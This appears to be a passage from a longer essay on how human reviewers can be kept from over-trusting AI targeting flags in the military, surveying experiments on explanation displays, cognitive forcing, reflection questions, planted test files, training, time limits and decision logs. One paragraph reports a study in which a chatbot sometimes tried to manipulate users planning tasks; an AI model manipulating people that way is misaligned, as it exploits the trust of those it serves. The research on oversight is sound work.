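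The closest military tests concern uninhabited vehicles. In the first experiment of *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025), 73 students chose the better of two vehicles for each of 150 missions. Software recommended one and was right 80% of the time. A basic display showed how much weight the software gave to travel time, fuel and the risk of discovery. A more detailed display also showed how the software had scored each vehicle and which conditions, such as rain, it had taken into account. If the software overlooked rain on a vehicle's route, the rain symbol appeared on the map but not in the software's calculation, so a careful student could find the mistake.

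Across two experiments, the detailed display made decisions faster but not more accurate. Letting people choose when to see it did not help either, and they chose it on only 41% of missions. When Tatasciore and colleagues combined these results with their earlier work on the same task, they found detailed displays did improve accuracy. But they also cite studies where such displays made people more inclined to agree with the software, so people rejected its wrong advice no more often, or even less often.

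Accuracy can therefore improve while wrong approvals increase. Suppose 80 of 100 flags are right. Without explanations, reviewers approve 70 of the right flags and 8 of the 20 wrong ones, for 82 correct decisions. With explanations, they approve 76 right flags and 10 wrong ones, for 86 correct decisions. The army would record an improvement, but two more people would be wrongly approved as targets. The same doubt applies to the experiments in which detailed information removed Israeli personnel's preference for human intelligence.

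### Making reviewers think before they agree

Cognitive forcing means interrupting people's quick judgments so they analyse a case more carefully. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where staff use checklists and pauses, or have to name an alternative diagnosis before accepting the first.

The best-known test with AI advice comes from *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), which analysed the answers of 199 people. They saw pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly in 75% of the questions. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others faced one of three forms of forcing: they answered before seeing the suggestion and could then change their answer, waited 30 seconds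 for the suggestion, or had to click a button to see it.

| | No AI | Suggestion and explanation at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Chose the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was right (calculated) | 40% | 72% | 67% |

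Forcing reduced acceptance of wrong advice by 16 percentage points. It also seems to have reduced acceptance of right advice by about five points, based on the calculated figures in the last row. Since the second drop was much smaller, people seem to have become somewhat better at telling good advice from bad, rather than just accepting less of it. But right advice was three times as common, so the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. After wrong advice, people were also still much worse at spotting the right ingredient than those who had never seen the AI.

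Whether that exchange is worth making depends on the precision of the army's flags. If reviewers responded as these participants did to 1,000 flags of which 650 were right, forcing would prevent 56 wrong approvals and lose about 33 right ones. If 950 were right, it would prevent only eight wrong approvals and lose about 48 right ones. An army that considers killing a civilian far worse than leaving a fighter alone might accept even the second result.

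The three forms of forcing did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that answering first works better than a pause. In the mock criminal cases described earlier, people who judged first were much more accurate until they saw the AI's wrong rating, and then many changed their answers. Recording the first judgment would at least let a supervisor see that the flag had changed the reviewer's mind. The supervisor could then send the file to someone who hadn't seen the flag.

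Judging before seeing the AI's answer can also lead people to reject good advice. Romeo and Conti describe Cabitza and colleagues' study of 12 radiologists and 44 cardiologists. Doctors who saw the AI's answer first were more accurate overall but more easily misled when it was wrong. Those who judged first tended to cling to their own answer if the AI disagreed, and could later trust the AI too much if it agreed.

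Prompting people to think more carefully does not always work. Tatasciore and Loft (2025), in *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice*, ran another experiment with simulated uninhabited vehicles. Whenever participants' trust seemed inappropriate, the software told them to take their time and check the display carefully. These instructions did not make their use of the advice more accurate, although a more detailed display did. This matters for armed forces because such instructions are easy to add to a screen and look like a safeguard.

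Requiring a written answer may not help. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment in which 150 people planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot that sometimes tried to manipulate them. Without a warning, they followed 71.7% of its manipulative recommendations. A warning at the moment of manipulation cut this to 53.7%, but a warning that also required a written response had no detectable effect. Writing may have distracted people from the chatbot's message, though the experiment did not measure attention. With only 30 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. It also measured compliance only with manipulative recommendations, so people who received the simple warning might have rejected good ones too.

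Participants in the meal experiment found the systems with forcing more complex, and those who enjoy thinking hard benefited most. A military reviewer who dislikes this may click through the pause as quickly as possible.

### Machines that ask questions

Jovchevski and colleagues support a more elaborate form of forcing called a reflection machine, which presents the user with questions about a recommendation instead of giving another recommendation. In Christo's case, the questions could be what else might explain his calls, or what evidence would change the analyst's mind. Developers have proposed such tools for medical decisions and for public authorities' use of facial recognition.

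Jovchevski and colleagues would place reflection machines at points in the targeting process where someone has the authority, knowledge and time to make a judgment, not add them as an extra level of approval. They accept that the tools are unsuitable for decisions that must be made within seconds. Christo's analyst had three minutes, so answering several questions could have used up the time needed to open the call log.

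Reviewers may also learn which answers the software accepts and type them without thinking. Jovchevski and colleagues suggest unpredictable follow-up questions that respond to what the user has written. A language model could generate these, but over months the user and the model might adapt to each other and the exchange might become routine. The questions could also be biased. If the software always asked about Christo's links to the enemy army and never about his family, it would strengthen the original suspicion.

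The case for reflection machines in targeting rests mainly on this reasoning. A good test would compare them with an ordinary pause of the same length, because any benefit might come from the extra time. It would also have to include correct flags, since a machine that prompts users only for reasons to doubt could lead them to reject everything.

### Planted errors

A reviewer who almost never sees a wrong flag may stop looking for one. An army could insert fictional files about people who are not members and record how many the reviewer approves. Airports similarly add images of weapons to X-rays of real bags, then tell the screener that the weapon was not real.

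Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had shown that people miss many rare objects in cluttered images, and in 2007 they tested a related remedy. They found that rarity changed people's threshold for reporting an object but not their ability to recognise it. Short practice sessions in which the objects appeared often, with full feedback, helped people keep a better threshold when the objects became rare again. Planted files might likewise make reviewers readier to call a flag wrong. Reviewers would then catch more mistakes but probably reject more correct flags, unless the feedback also taught them to recognise the signs of an error.

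Planted files would also give an army a set of cases with known answers, which war rarely provides. If a reviewer rejects 30 of 50 planted false flags, the estimated detection rate is 60%, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. The army would need to plant correct flags as well, because a reviewer who rejected everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

The fictional files have to contain realistic mistakes, but an army can plant only the kinds it already knows about. If the planted mistakes involve shared phones but the classifier's main fault is mistaking migrant workers for fighters, a high score for the reviewers would be falsely reassuring. The army must also make sure that nobody acts on a planted file when a reviewer approves it.

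### Training on the machine's failures

Training can let people see an aid fail before they have to depend on it. In 2008 Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested this with 24 people who used an automated aid to diagnose faults in a simulated process-control system. People who had experienced rare failures of the aid during training later checked its advice more thoroughly, but the training did not eliminate over-reliance.

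The order of these experiences matters. Romeo and Conti describe an experiment by Nourani and colleagues with 116 people. Those who saw a system's strengths first relied on it more and made more errors. Those who saw its weaknesses first made fewer errors but underestimated what it could do. A course that showed only the classifier's worst mistakes could therefore produce more reviewers like Carla, who rejected a correct flag because of an error the week before. Mixing failures with successes in realistic proportions would probably help more, especially if trainers explained what each failure looked like in the file.

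General warnings have had mixed results. In Kupfer's recruitment experiment, people checked more when they knew the AI could make mistakes, and those who checked more made better decisions. But in the mammogram study, telling radiologists good or bad things about AI made no significant difference.

Teaching people about their own thinking errors has also had mixed results. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* reports that such training reduced mistakes by mental health professionals in a randomised trial, but that training in cognitive forcing did not reduce medical students' diagnostic errors in another study. The West Point cadets' low rate of following wrong advice is encouraging for military training, but they differed from the public in too many other ways to attribute it to their education.

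### Independent evidence

Better displays and training cannot help much if nothing in the file contradicts a wrong flag. The reviewer then needs information that did not contribute to the score. Suppose a flag is right 65% of the time, and a reliable local source says the flagged man is a barber whose customers include soldiers. If sources say this five times as often about non-members as about members, the probability that he is a member falls from 65% to about 27%. Other independent evidence could raise the probability, so this remedy can correct too little trust in a flag as well as too much.

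Some support comes from an experiment in which Dikmen and Burns gave 40 students AI advice on loan applications. According to Romeo and Conti, students who were also given information about lending relied less on the AI's wrong predictions. The child welfare staff in Allegheny County could similarly compare a faulty score with what callers told them. Neither case involved military targeting, where an informant may be mistaken, frightened or settling a private quarrel.

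Software could help reviewers find contrary evidence. Jovchevski and colleagues discuss "defeaters", built-in signals that a recommendation may be unreliable or wrong. One signal might warn that someone else is probably carrying the phone, and another might show that all six calls went to the suspect's brother. The checks added to Maven after the Minab strike apply a similar idea to buildings. Too many signals could overload reviewers or lead them to dismiss every warning, and Jovchevski and colleagues say further research is needed to find the right number.

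### Time limits and rejection logs

Evidence does little good if the reviewer has no time to read it. Tatasciore and colleagues report that in earlier vehicle experiments, detailed displays did not protect people from the effects of other tasks or high time pressure. In a civilian experiment with 40 people, Cao and colleagues found that less time for the final decision strengthened the AI's influence, while more time to study the problem beforehand led people to trust their own judgment. The effect was weaker in a spatial reasoning task, so extra time does not help equally in every task.

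A limit on cases per hour would protect that time. US rules limit laboratory staff who screen cervical samples for cancer to 100 slides in 24 hours, spread over at least eight hours. At the same pace, a targeting analyst would have nearly five minutes for each flag. An army with 300 flags a day would need at least three analysts, or a higher threshold that produced fewer flags. The limit would cause delays, and some flags might be out of date before anyone reviewed them. More time also wouldn't help Ben until he knew what the score means.

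An army can use its logs to detect weak review if it also knows what share of its flags are correct. For example, if an independent check finds that 350 of 1,000 flags are wrong, but reviewers approved 980 of the 1,000, they must have approved at least 330 of the wrong ones.

If logging rules require reviewers to write a justification only when they reject a flag, approving it becomes the easy choice. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that such requirements make people less willing to challenge a machine, even when they have good reasons to. Requiring a short reason for every decision would remove that imbalance, though it would take more time.

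Holding people accountable may help, depending on what they are accountable for. In the flight simulation by Skitka and colleagues, it reduced errors only when participants had to answer for their overall performance or for accuracy. In Kupfer's experiment, emphasising responsibility had no significant effect on checking. An army that rewards analysts for rejecting flags could get more rejections without more checking, because analysts could reject flags at random.
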